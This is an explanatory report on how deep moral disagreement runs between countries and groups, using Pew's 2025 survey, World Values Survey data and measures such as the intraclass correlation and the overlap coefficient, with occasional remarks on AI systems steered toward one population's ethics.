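# How Deep Measured Moral Disagreement Runs Across Cultures and Political Groups

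## What moral disagreement is and how its size is measured

People disagree morally when they judge the same conduct differently. One person calls abortion wrong, another calls it acceptable, and a third does not regard it as a moral matter at all. Social scientists have used opinion surveys, questionnaires, invented dilemmas and fieldwork to study how much moral views differ between countries and between political parties. Their findings have a practical use now that developers can steer an AI system toward the moral views of a particular population. For example, they could help estimate how often a system that sincerely acted on the ethics of Nigerians would act differently from one that sincerely acted on the ethics of Germans.

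In 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96 percent of Nigerians and 5 percent of Germans call homosexuality unacceptable. Two systems that each followed their own country's majority would give opposite verdicts on homosexuality, but both would condemn married people having affairs, which 83 percent of Nigerians and 55 percent of Germans call unacceptable. Both would also let contraception pass, despite a wide gap in opinion, because only 47 percent of Nigerians and 2 percent of Germans condemn it. Following the majority is only one possible aggregation rule, a rule for turning a population's many views into one policy. We can't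 say how often the two systems would disagree until we settle what counts as disagreement and how to measure its size.

### Acts, values and foundations

Researchers who study a population's ethics may measure moral judgments, values or moral foundations. A moral judgment is a person's verdict that a particular act is right, wrong, acceptable or not a moral matter. A value, as psychologists use the word, is an abstract ideal such as equality or loyalty, which people rate by its importance in their lives. Moral foundations are more basic than values. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues proposed that five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) underlie people's judgments, and that groups weight these concerns differently.

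Cultures that agree on an abstract principle can still disagree about how it applies to particular acts. As Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, every culture prohibits some form of homicide, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation, and about which offences deserve execution. Similarly, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, cite earlier work in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as people in other European countries did, but endorsed gender equality less. In most of those other countries, people who cared more about equality in general also cared more about gender equality, whereas in Turkey the association was slightly negative.

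Their explanation is that people agree on what a value means but think of different behaviours as examples of it. To test this, they asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value matters. For "protecting the environment", 62 percent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, against 3 percent of the Indians. They then gave Brazilian and British students 137 examples to match with values, and both groups matched 86 of them with the value the researchers had in mind. This is fairly weak support for the explanation, and the Turkish result is better evidence. Only 25 to 45 students per country answered for each value, and differences as large as the one over rubbish were rare because students within each country disagreed so much among themselves.

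Disagreement at the top need not reach the acts, either. Someone who prizes loyalty above all and someone who prizes fairness can both condemn a treasurer who steals from the club. For the two imagined AI systems the acts matter most, since a system has to help with a particular request or decline it, and a study of abstract values could make the two look much closer than their conduct would be. (Whether a disagreement over acts would survive agreement on the facts is a further question.)

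### Strength and direction

Two groups can differ in strength, when they take the same side of a question but one holds its view more firmly, or in direction, when they take opposite sides. Nigerians and Germans differ in strength on extramarital affairs and in direction on homosexuality. A difference in direction is a majority reversal, in which most of one group condemns the act and most of the other does not.

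Dilemma experiments show that moral judgments can agree in direction but differ in strength. Awad and colleagues used a website to ask 70,000 people in 42 countries about three versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. In Switch, the man at the controls can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can also divert it, but the worker's body stops the trolley from going on to kill the five. In Footbridge, he must push a large man into its path. Averaged over countries, 81 percent of respondents accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. All 42 countries ranked the three cases in that order, but the share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied from country to country.

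It would be tempting to conclude that countries differ here only in strength. But the Footbridge average sits so close to half that countries need not differ by much for their majorities to land on opposite sides. A shared ranking of cases is compatible with a majority reversal on one of them. (The respondents were volunteers, about a third of them young, college-educated men by the researchers' own estimate, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations. The ranking is probably on firmer ground.)

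Majority reversal should be used alongside measures of size because it doesn't show how far apart two groups are. Groups at 51 and 49 percent count as a reversal although they barely differ, while Nigerians and Germans on contraception do not, although they are 45 percentage points apart.

### Gap, spread, share and overlap

The simplest measure is the between-group gap, the difference between two groups' averages or percentages on the same question. For affairs, the gap is 83 minus 55, or 28 points.

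A gap between groups means little without the within-group spread, which is how much members of one group differ from each other on that question. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread on a numerical scale. For questions with categorical answers, *The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2018) uses the chance that two people picked at random answer differently. If a share p of a group condemns an act and the rest do not, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. Counting every answer other than "unacceptable" as not condemning, the chance among Germans is 9.5 percent for homosexuality and 49.5 percent for affairs, which is close to the maximum.

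The intraclass correlation, or ICC, combines the gap between groups and the spread within them into one number. It is the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups, from 0 to 100 percent. For example, two groups of equal size might average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 2. Each average is 1 point from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between the groups is 1. The variance within them is 2 squared, or 4. The total variance is therefore 5, and the ICC is 1/5, or 20 percent.

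For yes-or-no answers Desmet and Wacziarg use a counterpart from population genetics, the fixation index:

share between groups = 1 − (average disagreement within groups ÷ disagreement in the whole population)

The share of variation that lies between groups ranges from 0, where knowing a person's group doesn't help in guessing their answer, to 100 percent, where the group determines it. With Nigeria and Germany weighted equally, the share is 83 percent for homosexuality but only 9 percent for affairs. The two countries differ by 28 points on affairs, yet more than nine tenths of the variation is within them.

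In most real data, only a small share of the variation in people's answers lies between groups. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) used the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about norms and attitudes since 1981. It found that 1 to 2 percent of the variation lay between ethnic groups in the same country, and about five times as much lay between countries. Such small differences are not necessarily harmless. The paper also found that civil conflict was more likely where people's ethnicity was more closely tied to their answers, though the tie was weak nearly everywhere.

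The overlap coefficient is the share of two groups' answer distributions that coincide, and 100 percent means the distributions are identical. Garcia-Rada and Norton (2020), in *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective*, explain it with five Democrats and five Republicans. Two Democrats and three Republicans answer yes. Changing one Republican's answer would make the groups identical, so four fifths of the answers match and the overlap is 80 percent. When a question has only two possible answers, the overlap is 100 minus the gap between the percentages of each group that answer yes.

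On a scale, the overlap between two groups depends on how large the gap between their averages is relative to the spread of answers within each group. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, calculate this overlap for bell-shaped distributions. When the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect, the overlap is 92 percent. It is 80 percent at 0.5 standard deviations and 69 percent at 0.8, which is conventionally a large effect. The two groups above that average 4 and 6 are one standard deviation apart and overlap by about 62 percent.

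Low overlap can mislead too. On a ten-point scale of trust in science, Indians averaged 6.05 and Libyans 8.92, and their answers overlapped by only 42 percent, the lowest figure for any pair of the 60 countries compared on that scale. But both averages lie above the midpoint, so on average people in both countries trust science, though Libyans trust it more. Hanel, Maio and Manstead, who made the comparison, therefore recommend reporting the absolute gap, as a percentage of the scale's length, alongside the overlap. The gap between the Indian and Libyan medians is 37 percent.

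### One example worked in full

Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another condemn an act, while in a second pair of groups, 95 and 75 percent condemn a different act. Both pairs have a gap of 20 points and an overlap of 80 percent, but only the first has a majority reversal, where most of one group condemns the act and most of the other doesn't. Two AI systems that each followed their own group's majority would always disagree about the first act and never about the second, and nobody could predict this from the gap or the overlap.

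One can also ask about individuals. Let p be the share of the first group that condemns an act and q the share of the second. Draw one person from each group. They disagree if the first condemns and the second does not, or the other way round, which happens with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Two people from the first group disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is

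p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q².

Subtract the second line from the first, and what remains is

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

So two people from different groups disagree more often than two people from the same group, and the difference between the two rates is the square of the gap. With a gap of 0.2, the difference is 0.04, or 4 percentage points, for both pairs.

| | 60% and 40% | 95% and 75% |
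|---|---|---|
| Between-group gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Overlap coefficient | 80% | 80% |
| Majority reversal | yes | no |
| Chance that two people from different groups disagree | 52% | 27.5% |
| Chance that two people from the same group disagree (average) | 48% | 23.5% |
| Extra disagreement across groups | 4 points | 4 points |
| Share of variation between groups (equal sizes) | 4% | 8% |

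The identity is a special case of a result by the statistician C. R. Rao. His *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients* (1980) defined the dissimilarity of two populations as the average difference between a member of one and a member of the other, minus the average difference between members of the same population. When a question has more than two answers, and all different answers are treated as equally far apart, the dissimilarity is half the sum of the squared gaps for the individual answers. Rao also showed that the total diversity of a mixed population splits exactly into a part within groups and a part between them, which gives the last row of the table.

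Because the gap is squared, a gap of 10 points adds only 1 percentage point of disagreement between individuals, whereas the 91-point gap between Nigerians and Germans over homosexuality adds 83. Moderate gaps, of the size that makes headlines, therefore add little, and a few very large ones account for most of the disagreement that group membership adds. In the 60/40 case, the two majorities are opposed, yet a person should expect to disagree with a stranger from the other group 52 percent of the time and with a stranger from their own group 48 percent of the time.

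Pew's survey contains a real pair much like the invented one. Fifty-six percent of Nigerians and 11 percent of Germans consider drinking alcohol unacceptable. This 45-point gap is the same size as the one for contraception, but only the alcohol gap is a majority reversal.

### What the different studies ask

A study's questions largely determine which of these measures it can supply. In national surveys such as Pew's, people judge specific acts. On the justifiability items of the World Values Survey, they rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable acts such as divorce or abortion are. Variance studies use such answers to calculate how much of the variation lies between countries. Researchers use the same tools to compare parties and political camps within one country. On moral foundations questionnaires, people report how much weight they give to concerns such as care or purity. Comparing scores across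 groups requires measurement invariance, which means that a score represents the same thing in every group.

Dilemma experiments make people choose between two harms. In the best known, the Moral Machine, visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Research on everyday norms and the rules most societies share covers conduct that surveys of contested issues tend to leave out. Other researchers try to separate differences in values from differences in factual belief or circumstances. In the newest studies, researchers ask moral questions of AI systems built for a particular public or steered toward one.

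## National surveys of which acts people call wrong

Asking a random sample of people about one act at a time is the most direct way to learn which acts a population condemns. Pew's 2025 survey, the source of the Nigerian and German figures above, is the newest large survey to do this. Outside the United States, Evans and colleagues used interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries, conducted between January and April 2025. Interviewers phoned people in 13 of the countries, ten of them European, and met them face to face in ten others. Australians answered mostly online. In the United States, 3,605 members of Pew's standing panel took part in March, and Pew asked panel members about homosexuality separately in May.

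Most of the national samples have about 1,000 people, so a figure near 50 percent could be off by three points or more by chance. Non-response is probably a bigger problem. In the United States, only 3 percent of the people Pew set out to reach answered, counting those who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights its American sample to match the population in age, education, religion and many other traits, but weighting can't correct the results if people who agree to surveys hold different moral views from otherwise similar people who refuse.

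The full breakdown of the three possible answers in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) contains differences that disappear when one looks only at the share who condemn. On contraception, for example, 8 percent of Americans and 1 percent of Swedes object, so the two countries look nearly alike. Yet 75 percent of Swedes called it acceptable, while 51 percent of Americans said it wasn't a moral issue at all. (Americans saw "morally wrong" in place of "morally unacceptable".)

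Interviewers recorded "depends on the situation" if a respondent volunteered it instead of choosing one of the three answers offered. On abortion, 26 percent of Israelis and 20 percent of Poles did so, presumably because their view depended on details such as how far along the pregnancy was or whether the woman's health was in danger. Pew did not record this answer in Australia or the United States, so people there who felt the same way mostly had to pick one of the three, and the figures for those two countries aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

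### Nine acts in 25 countries

Extramarital affairs drew the most disapproval in Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 77 percent of people call them wrong, and the share ranges from 53 percent in France to 92 percent in Indonesia and Turkey. Countries differ much more on homosexuality. The median share who call it wrong is 28 percent, with the lowest shares in Germany and Sweden and the highest in Nigeria. Abortion divides countries almost as widely, with 5 percent calling it wrong in Sweden and 93 percent in Indonesia.

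In ten countries a majority calls gambling wrong, and in another ten a majority calls it acceptable or not a moral issue. People object least to divorce and contraception. Only India and Nigeria have majorities that call divorce wrong. No country has a majority that says this of contraception, though India comes close at 48 percent.

Percentage of adults who call each act morally unacceptable, 2025:

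| | Affairs | Gambling | Abortion | Homosexuality | Divorce | Contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 83 | 72 | 86 | 96 | 55 | 47 |
| Kenya | 70 | 61 | 81 | 80 | 30 | 28 |
| India | 77 | 83 | 67 | 59 | 65 | 48 |
| Brazil | 77 | 61 | 73 | 28 | 21 | 18 |
| United States | 90 | 29 | 47 | 39 | 23 | 8 |
| Italy | 67 | 71 | 28 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Sweden | 77 | 32 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Median of 25 countries | 77 | 49 | 32 | 28 | 12 | 8 |

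Countries tend to be strict or lenient about most acts, with Nigeria and Indonesia among the strictest and Germany among the most lenient, but there are large exceptions. Swedes are more likely than Kenyans to call affairs wrong, and 59 percent of Swedes call marijuana use wrong, compared with 23 percent of Americans. In Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, most people call abortion wrong but most do not say the same of homosexuality, whereas in South Korea 56 percent condemn homosexuality and 42 percent condemn abortion.

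Differences in interviewing method can't explain much of the 91-point gap. Pew interviewed face to face in most of the strictest countries, and people may be slower to admit tolerance to a stranger in the room than over the phone, which might account for a few points. But Pew also interviewed people in person in Argentina and Mexico, where only 19 percent and 24 percent condemned homosexuality.

### Religion and country

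Within a country, people who say religion is very important to them usually condemn more than others do. But religious affiliation alone doesn't explain the differences between countries, because members of the same religion differ widely from one country to another. According to the Pew Research Center breakdown, 7 percent of Christians in Sweden call abortion unacceptable, compared with 40 percent in Spain, 59 percent in the United States and 85 percent in Nigeria. Among Muslims, 17 percent condemn divorce in Turkey, 44 percent in Indonesia and 74 percent in India, where 64 percent of Hindus also condemn it.

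A person's country is a much better clue than their religion to whether they call homosexuality or abortion wrong. On homosexuality, German Christians differ by 4 percentage points from Germans without a religion and by 92 points from Nigerian Christians. Among people without a religion, 59 percent of South Africans call abortion wrong, compared with 2 percent of Swedes. Alcohol is an exception in Nigeria, where 82 percent of Muslims call drinking wrong but most Christians do not (42 percent do). The national figure of 56 percent therefore doesn't represent either group.

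Sex, age and education matter less, though now and then they matter enough to reverse a majority. In Spain and South Korea most women call viewing pornography wrong and most men don't, with a gap of 22 points in both countries, as Pew Research Center found. Older people are generally stricter, except about affairs: 85 percent of Canadians under 40 condemn those, against 73 percent of their elders. (Differences between American parties are large enough to need their own treatment, later on.)

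### What changed between 2013 and 2025

Pew had asked about seven of the nine acts in 2013, in 40 countries, 22 of which it surveyed again in 2025. The median share across countries calling homosexuality unacceptable fell from 59 percent in 2013, a figure the USC Center on Public Diplomacy cites, to 28 percent in 2025. Most of that drop probably comes from the change in the list of countries, which in 2013 included Pakistan, Egypt, Malaysia and Ghana. In the United States disapproval barely changed, from 37 percent in Pew Research Center's *What's morally acceptable?*, the summary of the 2013 results, to 39 percent in 2025.

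Comparing the same countries at both dates shows less change. Disapproval of divorce fell in half of the 22 countries. It fell most in Kenya, from 59 to 30 percent, and by about 10 points each in Indonesia and Mexico. In India it rose from 53 to 65 percent, and Evans and colleagues attribute most of the rise to women. Disapproval of homosexuality and of abortion also fell in several countries. Results for affairs, gambling, alcohol and contraception are mixed.

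Even within one country, people can become stricter about one act and more lenient about another. The share of Indonesians who objected to contraception rose from 10 percent in 2013, as Christian Today reported at the time, to 28 percent in 2025, while Indonesians became more accepting of divorce. Some shifts may partly reflect changes in survey method. Pew Research Center has moved its American and Australian surveys from telephone to online and its Italian, Greek and Polish surveys from face-to-face interviews to telephone, and it advises caution about comparisons across such changes. Pew lists no such change for Kenya or India, which makes their opposite shifts on divorce more believable.

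### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey conducted seven waves of interviews between 1981 and 2022. Each wave draws a new sample, so the survey can track change in countries but not in individuals. The target population is all adults living in private households, regardless of nationality or language. The seventh wave required a probability sample with an effective size of at least 1,200 interviews per country, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people.

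Its justifiability items, unlike Pew's question, ask people to rate acts on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The list in EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, includes homosexuality, abortion, divorce, prostitution, euthanasia and suicide, as well as acts that far fewer people defend, such as stealing, taking bribes and wife-beating.

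Analysts must decide which answers on a ten-point scale count as condemnation. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) includes answers from 1 to 4. King's College London counts only 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and 8 to 10 as "justifiable", and places answers from 4 to 7 in neither category. Because the two rules treat an answer of 4 differently, percentages from different analysts may differ even when they come from the same interviews. Under the King's College rule, the share of Britons who call homosexuality justifiable was 33 percent in 2009 and doubled in little more than ten years.

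The survey's best-known product is the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, named after political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much religious doctrine matters. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how much autonomy people have, or want, in planning their lives. Each country's position comes from a statistical summary of ten indicators. According to a description hosted by KTH, a Swedish technical university, two dimensions capture more than 70 percent of the differences between countries on those indicators.

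The map is a rough guide to which acts people call wrong, because most of the questions behind it are about other things. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists the questions used for the traditional/secular axis: how important God is in the respondent's life, how proud they are of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, which qualities children should learn, and how justifiable abortion is. Only the last is about an act, so two countries could have the same score on this axis and still disagree about abortion.

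The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) concludes that countries have kept "astoundingly stable" positions relative to each other since the 1980s, while humanity as a whole is undergoing an "emancipatory moral progression" toward secular and self-expressive values. The word "progression" implies that this change is an improvement, which no survey could establish, but the claim that values have moved in this direction can be tested.

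### Have countries moved apart?

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They used data from 406,185 respondents in the 76 countries that had taken part in at least two waves, and the 40 questions about values that every wave had included. Some of these are justifiability items, and others cover topics such as which qualities children should learn. The questions use different scales, so Jackson and Medvedev converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1 and averaged the answers by country.

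For each question they then took the standard deviation of the country averages, wave by wave. If it rises, countries are spreading out. They also gave each country a distinctiveness score, its average distance from the rest of the world:

distinctiveness of a country = average over the 40 questions of |country's average − median of all countries' averages|

For instance, Albania averaged 0.57 on whether children should learn hard work, and the median was 0.55, so that question contributed a distance of 0.02.

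Both measures rose. Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on seven: the justifiability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and the importance of obedience in children. Variation between countries grew by 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution and 61 percent for euthanasia. All seven questions concern how much freedom individuals should have from the group, and countries diverged less on questions that had little to do with this.

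Increases like 141 percent look dramatic partly because the starting values were small. Across all 40 questions, the standard deviation grew by about 0.004 per wave on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 0.024 over the whole period. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, puts the overall increase at 28 percent. That is a real change, but it falls far short of the world dividing into opposing camps on every question.

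Later waves covered more countries, and a more varied set of countries will look more divided even if no one changes their mind. To check whether this explained the divergence, Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis on the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves, and again on a fixed set of 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Countries still diverged, but in the fixed set they did so only between the 1990s and the 2000s. Similarly, on the seven fastest-moving questions, most of the spread appeared by the fifth wave, in the mid-2000s, and then levelled off.

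Average answers to the seven questions became more tolerant in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but changed little in Asia and Africa. Jackson and Medvedev illustrate this with Australia and Pakistan. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. On divorce, Australia went from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistan from 0.10 to 0.15. Jackson and Medvedev describe the two countries' early answers as "not so different", which is fair for obedience but odd for divorce, where the gap was already about a third of the scale.

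They also conclude that countries have converged within regions. To test this, they reduced the 40 questions to two dimensions, measured the distance between every pair of countries, and tested what predicted it. Wealth was the strongest predictor throughout. Geographic closeness became a stronger predictor over time, with its standardised coefficient rising from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. The first figure rests on only 11 countries, but the third wave had 48 and gives 0.13, so the rise looks reliable. Neighbours now resemble each other more than they resemble distant countries, but "converged regionally" may be too strong, because this could happen if the regions drew apart and neighbours grew no closer.

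### Modernization and the direction of change

Surveys from 1981 to 2022 are evidence against classical modernization theory, which predicted that industry, trade and education would make all societies more alike, roughly on the Western pattern. Inglehart proposed a more cautious version of the theory. According to Talhelm, he thought economic development pushes societies in a common direction along "parallel trajectories", so the distances between them remain. That fits the stable rankings on the cultural map, but not the growing distances.

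Two societies can both become more tolerant of something and still end up on opposite sides of the question, if one changes faster. Hong Kong and Canada are a useful comparison because they grew rich at a similar pace, with income per head in both roughly doubling from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. By Jackson and Medvedev's figures, average acceptance of homosexuality rose over that period from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened from 0.20 to 0.30. In 2000 both averages were on the disapproving side of the midpoint, Canada's only just. By 2020 only Hong Kong's still was.

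If countries differ only in speed, the slower ones may catch up. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, offer a theory on which this would happen. They suppose that arguments from harm, fairness and liberty persuade nearly everyone, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity persuade only moral conservatives. Opinion should then drift toward whichever side of an issue has more of the widely persuasive arguments. In their model, l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, q is the share of liberals in society, d the chance of meeting an argument and s the chance that it persuades. At each step the share among conservatives changes by

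d × s × q × (l − c).

Conservatives follow liberals' changes in opinion as long as liberals are ahead of them, and they follow faster in a society with more liberals. Using data from 94 societies on 33 moral issues, Strimling and colleagues found that the balance of arguments predicted which way norms moved worldwide, and that the effect was stronger where people relied more on arguments from harm, fairness and liberty. Under their equations, all societies eventually reach the same norms, so any divergence would be temporary.

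Talhelm instead expects societies that start with different values to grow further apart as they get richer, because modernization gives people the means to act on values they already hold. His evidence comes from China, where provinces with a history of rice farming are more collectivist than provinces that grew wheat. The correlation between rice farming and an index of collectivist living arrangements rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, after decades of rapid economic growth. With only about thirty provinces, an increase of that size might be due to chance.

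The plateau since the mid-2000s fits better with countries changing at different speeds than with initial differences that keep growing, and Pew's figures on divorce give some further support. Kenyans were 37 points more likely than Americans to condemn divorce in 2013 but only 7 points more likely in 2025, because Kenyans' views changed and Americans' stayed the same. Western disapproval of divorce was already low by 2013 and couldn't fall much further, so falling disapproval elsewhere now narrows the gap. India doesn't fit this pattern, since its gap with the United States widened from 31 points to 42. The case for catching up is weaker for homosexuality. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center (2014) asked whether society should accept it. Between 2007 and 2013, agreement rose by 11 points in the United States and 10 in Canada, stayed at 3 percent in Indonesia and fell from 14 to 9 percent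 in Turkey. But the biggest rise was in South Korea, from 18 to 39 percent.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *World Value Drift* on Overcoming Bias, suspects that elites outside the West already hold views closer to Western ones than their compatriots do, and that the rest will eventually follow them. National averages cannot show whether he is right. The World Values Survey planned its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, and those results should help show whether the plateau was a pause or a turning point.

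### What a verdict leaves out

None of these surveys asked people why they answered as they did. One person might condemn divorce because God forbids it and another because it hurts children, and only the second would reconsider on learning that the children were fine. A scholar interviewed by Deseret News (2026) attributed the softening on divorce to the spread of neoliberalism and individualism. That may be right, but Pew measured neither, and India became stricter after opening its markets.

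The answers are also a poor measure of how strongly people hold their views. Pew counts a mild objection to gambling the same as an intense one. The justifiability scale is better in this respect, but a respondent who says an act is never justifiable may still hardly care about it. This matters to anyone basing policy on these opinions, because a 70–30 split looks the same whether or not the majority is indifferent and the minority passionate.

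Talhelm points out that divorce rates have risen and birth rates have fallen in most modernizing societies, so behaviour has converged in some respects even while stated values moved apart. Pew asked people what they personally believed about an act, not how they would treat someone else who wanted to do it. For example, 65 percent of Indians call divorce unacceptable, but Pew did not ask them whether a lawyer or an AI system should refuse to draw up the papers.

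## How much of the variation lies between countries and how much within them

People within the same country also disagree about moral questions. Sixty-one percent of Kenyans condemn gambling, but the other 39 percent, like most Swedes, do not. Judging how deep disagreement between countries runs therefore requires comparing it with disagreement within them. Researchers have done this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the overlap coefficient and a distance measure from population genetics. Most differences between countries look modest by all of these measures, and researchers disagree about what that means.

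### How to split the variance

Suppose the average answer to a question is 4 across all countries, one country averages 6, and a resident of that country answers 9. The resident is 5 points above the overall average. Two of those points are the country's distance from the overall average, and the other three are the resident's distance from the country's average. The same split works for everyone:

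answer − overall average = (country average − overall average) + (answer − country average)

Square both sides and add up over all respondents. The right-hand side then contains the squared country distances, the squared personal distances, and twice the product of the two. The products vanish, because within any country the personal distances above the average exactly cancel those below it. That leaves

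total variation = variation between countries + variation within countries

and the ICC is the between-country part divided by the total.

It helps to translate an ICC into a comparison of strangers. The average squared difference between two compatriots is twice the within-country variance, while for two people from different countries it is twice the total variance. The typical difference between people from different countries is therefore larger by a factor of

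1 ÷ √(1 − ICC).

People from different countries differ about 5 percent more than people from the same country when the ICC is 10 percent, and about 20 percent more when it is 30 percent.

The ICC also depends on things other than people's opinions. Someone who misunderstands a question or picks a number carelessly adds to the variation within a country, so noisy questions have lower ICCs. If noise made up half of the within-country variation on a question with an ICC of 20 percent, removing it would raise the ICC to 33 percent. The choice of countries matters as well, since a survey of Scandinavia will find less variation between countries than a survey of the world. (The World Values Survey interviews far fewer people per head in large countries than in small ones, so its ICCs give small countries more weight than their populations would.)

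### Sex and religion vary most

Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated ICCs for 243 variables from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Their main dataset covers 87,882 people in 59 countries. They grouped the variables by subject, using both the survey's own sections and the judgments of 20 English-speaking adults who sorted the questions into seven subjects.

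Questions about sexuality had the highest average ICC, at 31 percent, followed by religion at 26 percent. Corruption and migration averaged 17 percent each, the economy 13 percent, and science and technology 9 percent. The importance people attach to family hardly varied by country. In every subject, most of the variation was within countries. By the formula above, two people from different countries typically differ about 20 percent more than two people from the same country on sexuality, and about 5 percent more on science and technology.

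National borders are a crude way to divide people by culture, so Palikot and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven cultural zones, 791 regions, and 3,524 towns and other residential areas. The pattern barely changed, and correlations between the levels were above 0.92. This is reassuring but not surprising, because a town's average already reflects what its residents share with the rest of their country.

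Changing the set of countries made more difference. Adding the European Values Study brought the total to about 147,000 people in 88 countries, and the new results correlated with the old ones at only 0.60. The paper describes this agreement as strong, but at that level a fair number of variables must have changed places in the ranking. The top of the ranking is more secure, since earlier studies of other samples also found religion and sexual morality among the subjects on which countries differ most.

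Political attitudes also vary mostly within countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of 155 countries, found that 58 to 91 percent of the variation lies within countries, depending on which of five dimensions is measured. It also found almost no relation between a country's average position and how much its people disagree, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.24. Among countries with equal averages, some are three times as divided as others.

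The between-country share has probably grown. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' average values had moved apart since 1981, but they found no matching trend within countries, as disagreement rose in some and fell in others. Talhelm calculates that the standard deviation of country averages grew by 28 percent, which would mean that the between-country variance grew by about 64 percent. On a question where the ICC used to be 10 percent, it would now be about 15 percent.

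### Abstract values and Schwartz's reply

People in different countries agree more about abstract values than about sex or religion. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) tested the idea that a culture is a system of shared values, which implies that people should agree with their compatriots about what matters and disagree with outsiders. They used three datasets that measured values in different ways: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries.

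They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity, which concerns obeying rules and not upsetting others, varied in roughly the way the theory predicts. (Religious devotion may be another partial exception, since Palikot and colleagues cite an ICC of about 25 percent for it from this study.)

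Low ICCs could be an artefact if people rate themselves against their neighbours. Someone of average obedience in a very obedient country might report only middling obedience, which would hide the difference between countries. Differences in how readily populations choose the ends of a scale could also produce low ICCs. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both explanations.

Their result fits earlier work on how people rank values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared samples from dozens of countries and found that the rankings in 83 percent of the samples correlated at 0.80 or more with a common ranking. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because few people anywhere will say they don't care about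 helping those close to them. As the Turkish answers on gender equality showed, people can share an abstract value and still disagree about what it requires.

Schwartz still considered national culture important. In a later article, he argued that culture lies outside individuals, in the expectations that schools, courts, firms and laws place on them, rather than being the sum of their values. People respond to the same expectations in different ways. On his account, a country whose schools rank pupils and whose firms pay by results has a competitive culture even if many of its people dislike competing. National averages would then roughly indicate these cultural pressures, which should shift everyone's answers slightly in the same direction.

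This reply seems right about institutions, and it explains how a real cultural difference could exist despite a low ICC. But it makes the theory harder to test with surveys of individuals, because if wide disagreement within a country doesn't count against a shared culture, it is unclear what pattern of answers would.

### Overlap between countries and between other groups

Hanel, Maio and Manstead measured how much groups overlap on 22 variables, including values, trust and moral attitudes, using data from 86,272 World Values Survey respondents in 60 countries. They report that, across six kinds of group, the responses of two groups overlapped by more than 90 percent on average. Countries overlapped least, at an average of 84 percent, followed by religious denominations at 90 percent. The average was 96 percent for income groups, education levels and age cohorts, and 97 percent for women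 and men.

The 84 percent overlap is closely related to the ICC, though one emphasizes similarity and the other difference. The average gap between two countries in this study was 0.39 standard deviations. If country averages follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an ICC of about 11 percent, in line with what Palikot and colleagues found for the less divisive subjects.

Moral attitudes produced the lowest overlaps. On a scale of how justifiable people find acts such as abortion and homosexuality, Pakistanis averaged 1.6 out of 10 and the Dutch 6.7, on opposite sides of the midpoint. Only 6 percent of their answers overlapped, and their medians were 67 percent of the scale apart. On violence, including wife-beating, the lowest overlap was 28 percent, between Rwanda and Sweden. Every country's average on violence was on the disapproving side of the midpoint, even Rwanda's, at 4.5, so the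 countries differed only in how strongly they disapproved.

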